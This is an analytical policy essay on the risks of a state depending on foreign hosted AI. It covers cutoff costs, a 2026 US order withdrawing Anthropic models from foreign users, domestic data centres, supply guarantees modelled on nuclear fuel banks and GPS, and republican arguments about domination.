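The rarest event, a year-long cutoff, adds the most to the expected loss, and its probability is the hardest to estimate. Nobody can say with confidence whether that probability is 1 percent or 0.1 percent, yet the expected loss is $365 million at the first and $36.5 million at the second. If a cutoff is permanent, its duration should be counted as the time the country needs to get a replacement working.

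Even the first probability is little more than a guess. The US government withdrew a commercial model from foreign users once in the six years after OpenAI opened its first API in 2020. That averages 17 percent a year, but a single event is consistent with a true annual chance from less than 1 percent to about 60 percent. The risk also varies by country and has probably changed as models have become more dangerous.

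Averages have another weakness, which is that cutoffs are likelier in a crisis, when the losses are also highest. Suppose one year in ten is a crisis year:

| | Ordinary year | Crisis year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of a cutoff | 1% | 41% |
| Net daily loss | $30 million | $230 million |

The average chance of a cutoff is still 5 percent and the average daily loss still $50 million, so multiplying the averages gives $50 million again for a 20-day cutoff. But the correct calculation multiplies the chance and the loss within each kind of year before averaging:

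20 × (0.9 × 0.01 × $30 million + 0.1 × 0.41 × $230 million) = $194 million

The true expected loss is almost four times as large. Nearly all of it comes from crisis years, when the chance of losing the service and the cost of losing it are both high.

Governments impose sanctions during wars and serious disputes, so a state on bad terms with its supplier is more likely to lose access during a crisis. It may also need AI more at that time, for example to defend its power grid from hackers, and its fallback may slow down as everyone switches to it at once. For American allies, the link between crises and cutoffs is weaker. The June order followed a software test, and most of the countries it affected were not in a crisis of their own.

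An expected value also doesn't show how large a single loss would be. In the original example, a cutoff costs $1 billion. The United States could absorb that easily, but a small state might have to cut other spending or borrow at a bad time. It could reasonably pay more than the expected loss of $50 million a year to avoid the risk, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

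### What restrains suppliers

Providers have strong reasons to keep serving foreign customers. Anthropic, valued at more than $900 billion, was selling worldwide and had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing a few weeks before the order. Investors would pay much less for a company that could reliably sell only to Americans.

The US government had its own reasons to end the ban. It wants other countries to build on American chips and models, and Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that the order undercut this policy. Rozenshtein thought officials wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. These pressures did not prevent the order, but they probably helped keep it short.

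Reiners considers European fears of a deliberate "kill switch" exaggerated. In his view, the administration reacted hastily to an alleged jailbreak with the only tool it had, and if it wanted to coerce allies, it could choose methods that did less damage to its own companies. This is a good argument against expecting routine coercion of Europe, but a hasty mistake would interrupt the work of a European company that relies on the model just as much as a deliberate threat would.

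A supplier that cuts off service can also lose customers to rivals. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it advertised as available across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese developer Sakana promoted a new model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call these releases responses to the American action. Training a competitive model takes more than a few days, so at least the first two must have been nearly ready before the order, but it gave their developers a strong selling point.

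Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent among its top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and low prices explain much of it. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch. The figures show that dissatisfied customers have alternatives, but not how many left because of the order.

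Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the ban was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. If he is right, buyers are safest using models with close competitors. Competition restrains officials least when a model is far ahead of the rest, because customers cannot replace it. Officials also have the most reason to keep such a model from foreigners.

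Suppliers can lose customers without cutting anyone off. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to GPS. The United States used to degrade the GPS signal for civilians and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Russia, China and even Europe, a US ally, spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. This history gives suppliers reason to avoid even appearing unreliable.

China's government could restrict its developers' models too, so Chinese services offer only partial protection. Open-weight models reduce this risk because nobody can withdraw a copy that a user has already downloaded. But a state without chips still needs someone else's data centre to run the model, and the operator can also end its service.

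These incentives protect large markets better than small ones. By the World Bank's figures, poor countries buy hardly any American cloud computing, so cutting off one of them would cost US providers very little revenue. The cutoff might still worry other customers, but probably much less than the June order did, especially if the country were unpopular in Washington and Brussels. An American company like Legion would also have little reason to go to court.

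## What domestic data centres and supply guarantees would add

No country supplies all of its own AI. Even the United States relies on Taiwanese factories to make its chips and on Dutch machines to equip those factories. For nearly every other state, the realistic alternative to remote access is a domestic data centre filled with imported chips, a supplier's promise to keep selling, or both.

### Chips keep working when a service stops

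A provider must deliver a cloud or API service continuously, but it delivers a chip only once. The June 2026 directive cut off foreign users from two Anthropic models within hours. If the US government had banned chip exports instead, chips already installed abroad would have kept working.

How long domestic data centres would be useful depends partly on who runs them. The table covers the case where a supplier state turns hostile and each data centre already holds a model it can run.

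| Arrangement | First day | After a year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model access | Stops | Still stopped, unless another provider steps in | The same |
| Data centre at home, foreign operator | Stops if the operator obeys an order | Runs if the state has taken over the site and found staff for it | Fewer working chips, all outdated |
| Data centre at home, local operator | Keeps running | Runs without new chips, and perhaps without software updates | Fewer working chips, all outdated |

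There is little public evidence on how fast AI chips wear out. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s roughly 200 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, which is unlikely, about 8 percent of the chips would have failed each year, leaving two-thirds after five years. Even at that rate, a ministry that needed 64 working chips for five years could allow for failures by buying about 100 at the start.

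Chips also need power supplies, cooling pumps and network parts, many of them foreign. If foreign suppliers cut them off, owners can often improvise. Russian airlines, for example, still fly Western jets although the manufacturers stopped supplying them with parts in 2022, partly by stripping grounded aircraft and buying parts through third countries.

Domestic data centres that use Nvidia chips would still depend on Nvidia's software. It keeps running after support ends, but it stops getting security fixes, and a new AI model may need a version that the country can no longer legally obtain. Owning chips would also lose much of its advantage over foreign cloud or API access if manufacturers built them to need regular permission to run.

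Old chips also fall behind new ones, though better methods partly make up for this. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The estimate concerns training, but small models have improved too. A five-year-old chip can therefore run a better model than it could when new, as long as somebody abroad keeps releasing such models.

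### Who operates the world's data centres

A government can close a data centre abroad by ordering the company that runs it to shut it down. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) lists 775 data-centre projects outside the United States to estimate how often that company is American. In mid-2024, Richardson, Yi and colleagues asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries. They checked the news reports, government announcements and industry sources by hand before recording anything.

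The list covers 123 countries and about $360 billion of investment, some of it only planned. Few projects disclose their chip counts, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity. By that measure, American companies operated 48 percent of the total.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
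| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Local, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these included many of the most expensive. The largest uncertainty is who operates the projects in the last row. If all the unidentified operators were American, the American share of investment would be 84 percent, but that is improbable because the press almost always mentions Amazon or Microsoft when they are involved.

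The 48 percent figure may also overstate American control. The researchers counted Equinix as an operator, for example, although it mainly rents space and power to customers who run their own machines. The US government would find it harder to control computing through such a company than through a cloud provider. The list probably leaves out many Chinese projects, and it ends before the large Gulf agreements of 2025.

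Richardson and colleagues, writing partly for American officials, present operators as a way to regulate chips that have already left the United States, which export controls do badly. A host government has reason to worry that American officials could use operators in this way.

The CNAS index of government-backed AI projects, published in April 2026 and updated in August, counts a wider range of foreign partners, including companies that only sell equipment. It now lists 184 projects in 67 countries. More than three-fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, or about half of all projects. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 percent since April, though a project can use foreign chips without announcing it.

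Counting a project's partners does not show how much their roles differ. In the index, Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, and the American company Oracle operates it. Adastra2, a €25 million machine in Montpellier, has 112 chips from the American company AMD, but a French public computing centre runs it. An order from the US government could disrupt the Abu Dhabi cloud immediately, but could only deny Adastra2 repairs and replacements.

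Meinhardt and colleagues find that the products American companies sell as "sovereign" mostly replace one kind of dependence with another. Nvidia has helped to set up "AI factories" in 25 countries. These are complete data centres that it can sometimes install within 90 days. A country that buys one no longer needs an American cloud company, but it may have to rewrite much of its software if it later switches to another manufacturer's chips. OpenAI offers to run its models in local data centres, but customers cannot inspect or modify the models. The company has also shelved its British data-centre project.

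The most independent of these products is an air-gapped cloud inside the customer's own building. It could keep running after an order to stop service, though Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about whether every such system is really separate. Their institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate these doubts.

### A small reserve for essential services

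A state can soften a cutoff of foreign access without having enough chips for its whole economy. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend enough local inference capacity for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure, alongside other modest investments. Their cost figures are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Investment | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Local inference capacity | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of foreign models |
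| Legal control of data, and power to audit AI systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Adapting a model to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by foreign developers |
| Testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or run models |

$45 million would buy eight racks, or 576 recent Nvidia chips, at the rack price used earlier to compare renting with owning. These chips could process nearly 50 billion tokens a day running a large open-weight model. That is about 16 times what the 300 hospitals in the earlier example would need, which leaves capacity for tax offices, emergency services and power companies.

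The same reserve could support fewer than 5,000 agent tasks a day if each used ten million tokens. It could not replace the foreign services that a country's programmers and office workers use, so the government would have to decide who gets served first before a cutoff happens.

Under the Diffusion Framework, 576 of these chips would have used about 4 percent of a capped country's allowance and would need nearly four years to reach the framework's threshold for frontier training. A supplier worried about frontier models could therefore permit such a reserve at little risk, though an army could still use the chips. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) similarly recommends that the United States and its closest allies keep frontier training and that partners receive smaller amounts of compute, but embargoed states would get none under either policy.

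A weaker model can be good enough for some of this work. Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, which is well below the frontier. The canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translated them better than one of Meta's models, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

The UK government has committed £2 billion to public computing, and its AI capacity grew about tenfold within a year. But its main machine draws about five megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws at least 25 times as much. British users still lost access to Fable 5 in June, along with everyone else. However large its domestic reserve, a state that wants continued access to the best closed models needs a guarantee from whoever controls them.

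### Contracts, treaties and second suppliers

In *Import Imperatives*, a guide for countries that buy AI from abroad, Leicht divides the risks of dependence into rising prices, diversion of scarce computing to other customers, and an outright cutoff. A contract can deal fairly well with the first two by fixing prices and reserving capacity. Leicht thinks ordinary API terms are too weak for this and proposes agreements between governments and developers that would also set conditions for private buyers.

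A contract with a company gives little protection against an order from the company's government. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that businesses that lost Anthropic's models in June usually had no claim, because the law required the withdrawal. A state therefore needs a promise from the supplier's government as well. An analyst of AI deals said in an interview published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that no deal yet guaranteed access to frontier models. The United Arab Emirates had struggled to get permission even for the chips.

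The US government has a programme that could include such promises. In April 2026, the Commerce Department began taking applications from groups of American companies that want federal support to sell chips, data centres and models abroad as a package, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski want importing states to insist that these packages include enforceable guarantees of continuity.

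Suppliers under different governments can back each other up, but one government may demand exclusivity in return for guaranteeing supply. The Emirates accepted limits on technology cooperation with China as part of their agreement with the United States. An excluded state that agreed to exclusivity could have a stronger guarantee from Washington but no alternative if Washington broke it.

Countries can also pool their resources. The European Union plans four or five sites with about 100,000 AI chips each, far more than a small member could afford. Uppsala University (2026) describes a partnership that would train models jointly and guarantee its members access to them. Sweden, for instance, might contribute low-carbon electricity while other members contribute chips or data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) presents such cooperation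 as a way for mid-sized economies to avoid both depending on foreign AI and being weakened by using too little AI.

Countries that pool their compute would rely on neighbours instead of a distant supplier, but neighbours may also disagree over who gets served first in a crisis, and the chips would still be imported. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop, warns that Washington might see an independent group as a threat and try to break it up by offering its members separate deals. Leicht suggests a cheaper version, in which European allies keep a developer such as France's Mistral in business as a common fallback.

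### What nuclear fuel guarantees achieved

Governments have long tried to persuade other states to buy nuclear fuel instead of making it. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to contain between 3 and 5 percent of the isotope uranium-235. The plant that enriches it can also enrich it further for use in a bomb, so suppliers would rather sell fuel than enrichment technology, much as some would rather sell AI services than chips.

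Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The article does not mention enrichment, and states still dispute whether the right includes it. It also does not oblige any state to sell fuel to a particular buyer.

India's experience shows that even a specific supply promise can be fragile, though India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Four years later Congress barred fuel exports to countries like India unless they opened all their nuclear sites to inspection, which India refused to do. President Carter approved a further shipment in 1980,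 and the Senate let it proceed by two votes. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would take over the supply.

A later law thus overrode a signed agreement after the buyer's actions had alarmed the supplier. An AI guarantee could fail in the same way. But the Tarapur reactors kept running because other countries could make the fuel, and France, China and Russia each supplied it at different times.

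The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has since created a fuel bank to make cutoffs less threatening. The agency owns 90 tonnes of enriched uranium at a plant in Kazakhstan, enough for one full load of a large reactor. Donors gave about $150 million, and the uranium arrived in 2019. A state whose supply fails for political reasons can buy from the bank at market price if it meets the agency's inspection requirements. The agency's head decides whether a state qualifies, so the original supplier has no veto.

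No country is known to have used the bank. Most states with nuclear power have never built enrichment plants and buy from a market with several sellers, which suggests that secure imports can satisfy most buyers.

Some states wanted their own enrichment plants anyway. Iran often cites Eurodif, an enrichment company based in France, in which it bought a stake in the 1970s. Iran stopped its payments after the 1979 revolution, later asked for enriched uranium and received none. Because Iran built enrichment sites in secret, other governments had reason to suspect that it also wanted the option of a bomb, which no fuel guarantee could provide. Brazil and Japan built plants partly to secure their supply and partly to develop their own industries.

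Suppliers also tolerate more from some states than from others. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks* notes that the Trump administration insists on zero enrichment in Iran but in late 2025 backed a process leading to civil enrichment in South Korea. A state not favoured by Washington would have reason to doubt that a general promise about AI applied to it.

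### GPS and Galileo

Close allies can doubt a supplier too, as Europe did with GPS. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000, and in 2007 it announced that its next generation of satellites would lack the equipment to do so. This was a stronger commitment than a policy statement because a later president could not easily reverse it. But the United States could still deny the signal in a chosen region, and Europe went ahead with its own system, Galileo, which began service in 2016.

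Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a guarantee is never fully credible when one state controls the system. That may be too strong, since Europe built its rival to GPS partly because it wanted a space industry, and most countries never built a rival and rely on other countries' satellites. An ordinary phone now combines signals from American, European, Russian and Chinese satellites. Because a few large powers built their own systems, everyone else has a safer service at no extra charge. More developers of strong AI models in more countries could have a similar effect, although their customers would have to pay for and test each service.

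### Why AI is harder to guarantee than fuel

Leicht notes that a running AI service cannot be stored as enriched uranium can. Enriched uranium keeps for decades, and a reactor usually runs for one or two years between refuellings, so a missed delivery leaves time to find another seller. A state can store chips and model files, but the chips age and the files fall behind newer models.

An AI equivalent of the fuel bank therefore could not keep all its chips in one place, as the fuel bank keeps its uranium in Kazakhstan. Users elsewhere would again depend on a remote service, and its operator or host government could refuse them access. The chips would have to be in each country, or at least in each region, and somebody would have to keep replacing them.

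Chips also give the buyer more than reactor fuel does, because chips supplied to run models can also train them, whereas fuel cannot enrich more uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" based on the nuclear solution to this problem. Member states would restrict large exports of the best chips to any country that had not passed inspections by a new international agency. Compliant states would have a more secure supply of chips, but would have to open their data centres to inspectors.

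### What a credible guarantee would contain

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish three things that leading AI states could share: the resources for making AI, such as chips and data; access to finished systems; and money earned from them. They warn that powerful states could use any of the three to pressure weaker ones. A guarantee of access alone is the easiest to withdraw, so it needs support from the other two. Together with the nuclear and GPS cases, the published proposals suggest these terms:

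- Published grounds for restricting access, and consultation with the importing state beforehand. Woodward and Rogoyski ask for both, along with exemptions for allies and remedies for users.
- A minimum level of service. A supplier needs to be able to withdraw a model that proves dangerous, but it could promise not to withdraw every model at once. Anthropic's older models stayed available during the June ban, so this would cost suppliers little.
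- Chips and model files inside the importing country, enough for essential services, with a right to buy replacements. This is the only term that still works on the day the supplier breaks the others.
- A judge other than the supplier. The head of the IAEA decides whether a state may buy from the fuel bank, and a similar body could decide when a cutoff entitled a state to replacement chips or money.
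- A cost for breaking the promise, such as a deposit that the supplier would forfeit.

The supplier's government has to agree to nearly all of this, and the workshop memo from Stanford FSI finds that many countries do not currently see the United States as a credible long-term partner. According to the memo, guarantees will probably work best where the importer has something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. That protection may be temporary, because a supplier that has felt such pressure will look for other sources.

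States with nothing to bargain with would need help from others. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) calls for financing and technical support so that more regions can run AI systems themselves, and notes that the UN Secretary-General has proposed a global fund for AI. A $1 billion fund could pay for about twenty reserves of the size described here, not counting staff and electricity, but the countries would still need permission to import the chips.

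## Whether dependence on foreign providers is itself a form of denial

Customers depend on a supplier's willingness to keep its promises, even if it keeps them all. Critics of chip limits see that dependence as a form of denial, while defenders reply that a state that can buy AI services lacks nothing important. Both can be right, because the critics mean denial of control and the defenders mean denial of access.

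### Three meanings of denial

A state can lack the benefits of AI, lack the ability to produce them, or have them only as long as somebody else allows it.

| What the state lacks | Example | Does remote access help? |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits of AI | An Iranian hospital that cannot open an account with the main American developers | Yes, wherever providers are willing and allowed to sell |
| The ability to produce them | A country whose firms use AI every day but cannot train or run a model | Partly, since customers can train models on rented chips within legal limits |
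| Secure possession of them | A tax office whose foreign model works well until the provider or its government withdraws it | No, and heavier use of a single service makes the problem worse |

The narrowness argument concerns the benefits of AI, and it is mostly right for ordinary users whose providers are allowed to sell to them, as Norway's heavy use of AI suggests. A state can also possess AI securely without getting its full benefits, for example by running an old open-weight model on its own chips.

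Being unable to produce something is rarely alarming by itself. Most countries do not build airliners, but their citizens can still fly on them. Being unable to produce AI matters if producing it brings skills or income that using it does not, or gives producers power over everyone else.

### Power that nobody uses

The most developed argument against having something only as long as someone else allows it comes from republicanism, a school of political philosophy with roots in ancient Rome. Roman writers held that a slave with a kind master was still a slave, because the master could stop being kind.

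The Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit is the best-known modern defender of this idea. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines domination as another agent's power to interfere in a person's choices more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or deceiving the person about it. Pettit's example is a worker who can speak out about politics only because the employer, who could fire the worker for it, chooses not to.

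Hosted AI is a close parallel. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) concludes that the June order showed other countries that Washington "could withhold access at will". By Pettit's definition, Washington has that power even while the service is working normally.

Pettit objects to such power only when it affects the basic liberties, which are important choices that everyone in a society can make at the same time, such as speaking, moving house or signing contracts. People need enough protection in these choices to look others in the eye without reason for fear or deference. They may need no protection against trivial penalties, and social pressure can sometimes restrain the powerful as effectively as a law.

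The power to end a service lets a foreign supplier influence a customer's unrelated choices, even if, as one could fairly object, refusing to sell is not itself interference. A provider that ends a service takes away something it had supplied, and the customer may never have had a right to it. But the supplier can also use the threat of ending the service to penalize other choices. Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, counts economic sanctions as interference because they replace an option with one that carries a penalty. If a government wanted to tax American technology companies and Washington threatened to cut off its hospitals' AI, the government could no longer impose the tax without losing the AI.

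### From persons to states

The same essay extends the argument from persons to states. Pettit proposes a set of "sovereign liberties", choices that every people can make without preventing others from doing the same. They exclude attacking other countries or damaging the climate. His rough test of whether a state is free in these choices is whether its representatives can talk straight to other governments without having to plead.

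Pettit thinks the domination of a state matters because of its citizens, not because it harms the state in itself. If a foreign power can block a country's laws, the country's voters no longer fully control their own government. He makes a similar point about a benevolent colonial government, which may protect people well from one another but is under no pressure to keep doing so.

Companies, as well as governments, can hold such power. Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni argue in *What is a Free State?* that globalisation has created new ways for both to dominate states. Ronzoni (2024) later adds, in *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?*, that the stronger party often doesn't need to make a threat. For example, a government that fears a company will move its factories abroad may weaken its labour laws in advance.

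A health minister whose hospitals rely on one American AI model might similarly soften a privacy law before anyone in Washington complains. This prediction from the theory would be hard to confirm, because a minister who gives way in advance leaves little evidence.

Niko Kolodny disputes parts of Pettit's account. He thinks the more basic wrong is one person's inferiority to another. He holds that this relation exists only between individuals, so a ministry could not be Google's inferior. Pettit can reply that the ministry's dependence still exposes citizens to a power they do not control.

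*The Domination of States* (Gädeke 2016) challenges Pettit's view that only states that represent their people can validly object to outside domination. Gädeke argues that dominating any state also dominates its people, at least in their basic power to decide how to govern themselves. The disagreement matters for chip controls because several embargoed states are dictatorships. On Pettit's view, Iran's government could not validly object to outside domination, but on Gädeke's, Iranians have reason to object to outside power over their state even though they do not control it.

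### Cutting users off and watching them

Farrell and Newman (2019) observe in *Weaponised interdependence* that many global networks grow around a few hubs, because new members prefer to join where most others already are and central companies learn more from their larger traffic. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but a government with authority over a hub can use it to coerce others.

Farrell and Newman describe two ways a government can exploit its control over a network hub. It can deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could observe everyone else.

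To use a network hub against other states, a government needs control of the territory where the hub sits and laws that let it give orders to the hub's owners. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States and its allies could monitor and block users of the main financial messaging network, provided the allies agreed. They thought Washington could collect information on the internet without its allies, but lacked the legal means to demand that companies cut other states off.

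The United States now has some version of both powers over hosted AI. It can demand data under the CLOUD Act, and it cut users off with the June 2026 order. Woodward and Rogoyski call the order "a chokepoint being closed" and point out that the hub here is a handful of products and the cloud systems that serve them.

The power to read a customer's data can reinforce the power to cut off its service. Payment records show whom a ministry pays, while its prompts may include a draft budget or its position in trade talks. Somebody who could read those prompts would know where a cutoff would do the most harm. The law limits such access, and an American warrant for a criminal investigation is very different from routine surveillance of a foreign ministry.

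Fear of surveillance can drive customers away even when it is exaggerated. Kerry saw this as acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents on American surveillance. The first report wrongly claimed that the National Security Agency was tapping directly into internet companies' servers. President Obama then assured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. The US government later published more about its surveillance and added safeguards for foreigners, but the EU's highest court still struck down two successive agreements on sending data to the United States.

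The theory of hubs only partly fits AI. Farrell and Newman use Facebook as an example of a service that people find hard to leave unless their friends leave too, but a chatbot works just as well if the user's friends prefer another one. Farrell and Newman also exclude from the theory goods that many suppliers sell without a shared network, and the market for running open-weight models nearly fits that description. The theory better fits control over the best closed models and the most advanced chips, because few companies can supply either.

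Control also weakens when people can copy the product. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and how Washington had dropped most of the limits by 2000. People can share open-weight models in the same way, but they can't copy the chips needed to run them.

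### Skills, revenue and bargaining power

The economic case against dependence is older than AI. Around 1950 the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch argued that countries exporting raw materials and importing manufactured goods tended to fall behind, because their exports lost value relative to their imports. Later writers developed this into dependency theory, which holds that trade with rich countries can itself keep poor countries poor. The stronger versions of the theory are hard to reconcile with South Korea and Taiwan, which grew rich while trading heavily with larger economies, though their governments also worked hard to build local industry.

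A country that imports all its AI services sends the payments abroad, but one that builds its own data centre still sends much of the money abroad. For the rack of Nvidia chips used earlier to compare renting with owning, equipment makes up about 60 percent of the yearly cost, and a typical buyer would import nearly all of it. At most 40 percent would go to local staff, landlords, lenders and power companies.

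The payments are also small compared with what users may gain. The hospital in the earlier example would pay about $12,000 a year to summarise 365,000 files. If each summary saved a clerk five minutes, the hospital would save about 30,000 hours, worth roughly $35,000 even at a wage of $200 a month. Lost revenue is therefore a weak reason to avoid foreign AI for this kind of task.

The loss of skills is a stronger objection. Engineers who train models and run large clusters learn things that API customers do not, and some of them go on to start companies. India's Sarvam AI trained its own models on subsidised chips in India. But owning a data centre does not guarantee such learning, especially if a foreign company operates it and brings its own engineers.

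*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) compares the companies that sell "sovereign" AI with the oil companies that worked in the Middle East in the last century. Those oil companies signed concession agreements, which gave them exclusive rights over land in oil-producing countries. Host governments remained formally sovereign while foreigners controlled their most valuable industry. Yew and colleagues see a similar risk when a government buys a complete AI system and lets the seller decide what sovereignty means.

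The history of oil also shows why skills affect bargaining power. When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, foreign technicians left and a British-led boycott stopped nearly all its oil exports. Saudi Arabia bought out Aramco's American owners in stages between 1973 and 1980, and the company kept producing. A state that hopes to take over a foreign-operated data centre would do better to follow the Saudi example and train local staff beforehand. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology such projects transfer.

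Those who compare AI companies to foreign oil companies acknowledge that the comparison has limits. The oil companies came to buy something the host countries had, whereas AI companies are mainly selling. Oil also stays where it is, so a host government's bargaining position could improve once a company had paid for its wells. A government can also seize a data centre, but the chips will be outdated within a few years and the government may have no legal way to replace them.

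Other critics use the term "digital colonialism" for foreign companies' control over a country's data, language and public debate. Yew and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 produced an answer calling the Dokdo islands disputed between Japan and South Korea. South Korea's government rejects that description, and the answer encouraged efforts to build Korean models. The case shows that foreign models can influence sensitive national questions, but it is weak evidence of harm, because Japan does claim the islands. A model that works poorly in Korean would harm ordinary Koreans more than one that describes a territorial dispute.

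Colonial rulers also used force, which no AI company does to win customers. The comparison with colonialism works better for the concentration of control. According to a Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project report cited in Prospect, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control 85 percent of Canada's cloud resources, and close to 70 percent in most countries. Canada is rich and democratic, so its dependence cannot simply be the result of poverty or colonial rule.

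### How far ordinary trade answers the complaint

All trade creates dependence, but on the republican view dependence is not always domination. Pettit thinks freedom requires independence from other people's wills, not self-sufficiency. Finland depends on imported coffee, but few people would say its suppliers dominate it, because it buys from many countries and none of them could influence its laws by refusing to sell. By this reasoning, imported AI is a problem only where the buyer has few real alternatives.

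Suppliers depend on others too. American developers need foreign customers, Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* compares American control of frontier models with China's control of magnets and Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, political scientists whom Farrell and Newman criticise, argue that such dependence is usually mutual and that new hubs will reduce inequalities over time.

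Mutual dependence protects some states much more than others. The Netherlands could respond to a cutoff of AI services by threatening to restrict its supply of chipmaking machines, but Kenya has no comparable threat. The world may depend on many countries while most of them have little influence over the United States.

Very few states could make all their own AI in any case. Singh and Sengupta offer a simple model of how far a government should go. Openness to foreign AI brings benefits that level off as openness grows, while its risks grow in proportion to it. With their symbols simplified, the best level is:

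openness = b ÷ c − 1 ÷ k

Here b is the weight of the benefits, c is the harm from exposure per unit of openness, and k measures how quickly the benefits level off. Openness runs from 0 (no foreign AI) to 1 (full integration). If b is 1, c is 2 and k is 4, the best level of openness is 0.25. If guarantees or a second supplier halve c, the best level rises to 0.75. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a government worried about domination need not aim for self-sufficiency, and can sensibly rely more on foreign providers when the terms are safer. Ronzoni similarly wants common international rules that protect states from domination while they continue to trade.

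Most states could never be self-sufficient. This therefore does not answer the complaint, but it helps to decide what a remedy should look like. A country of two million people gains more from having several suppliers and a fair procedure than from having its own frontier model.

### When danger may justify a denial

A restriction can deny a state something important and still be justified. If a government planned to use advanced chips to develop biological weapons, other states would have good reason to withhold the chips. Pettit's sovereign liberties do not include a liberty to attack other peoples, so stopping an attack would not violate those liberties.

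The harder cases involve access that may be dangerous but also has many harmless uses. Supporters of a limit would need to show that the danger is serious, that the limit reduces it and that a milder measure would not be enough. A republican would also ask whether the officials follow known rules and answer to anyone outside their own government. The order of June 2026 might conceivably have passed the first three tests, but it had no published criteria and, at first, no exemption for allies.

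Anyone who argues that the danger justifies the loss accepts that the loss may be large, whereas the narrowness argument is that the loss is small because limits on chips leave ordinary uses untouched. Officials can use both arguments for different groups of states, but they cannot use the danger to show that excluded states lose little.

### A test with three parts

Whether a particular user's dependence is harmful depends on three questions:

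1. How free is the supplier to withdraw? The answer has to cover the supplier's government, which may be able to override any contract.
2. How costly is it to leave? The cost includes the time needed to restore the same quality of service. A second provider counts for little if the same government could shut both down.
3. Can the user contest a decision? This requires someone independent of the supplier who can reach a decision before most of the damage is done.

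Dependence is dangerous when the provider is free to withdraw service, switching is hard, and the user cannot contest the decision in time. The absence of one of these conditions can make up for the presence of the others. For example, if a user can switch within minutes, the provider's right to close the account hardly matters.

| User | Supplier's freedom to withdraw | Cost of leaving | Power to contest |
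|---|---|---|---|
| Shop owner using a chatbot | High | A few minutes | Almost none |
| Ministry with one foreign supplier | Limited by contract, but high for the supplier's government | Months of work | Some against the provider, little against its government |
| State limited by rule to foreign-operated data centres | High, though the buildings and chips stay in the country | Very high while the rule lasts | Strong over the site, weak over the rule |

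A shop owner who uses a chatbot to write product descriptions has almost no power over the provider. But if the account closes, the owner can open one elsewhere or write the descriptions by hand, so the loss is close to Pettit's trivial penalty. It would be more serious for a shop in Cuba, where the main American developers do not sell, or for one that had built its whole ordering system around a single company's tools.

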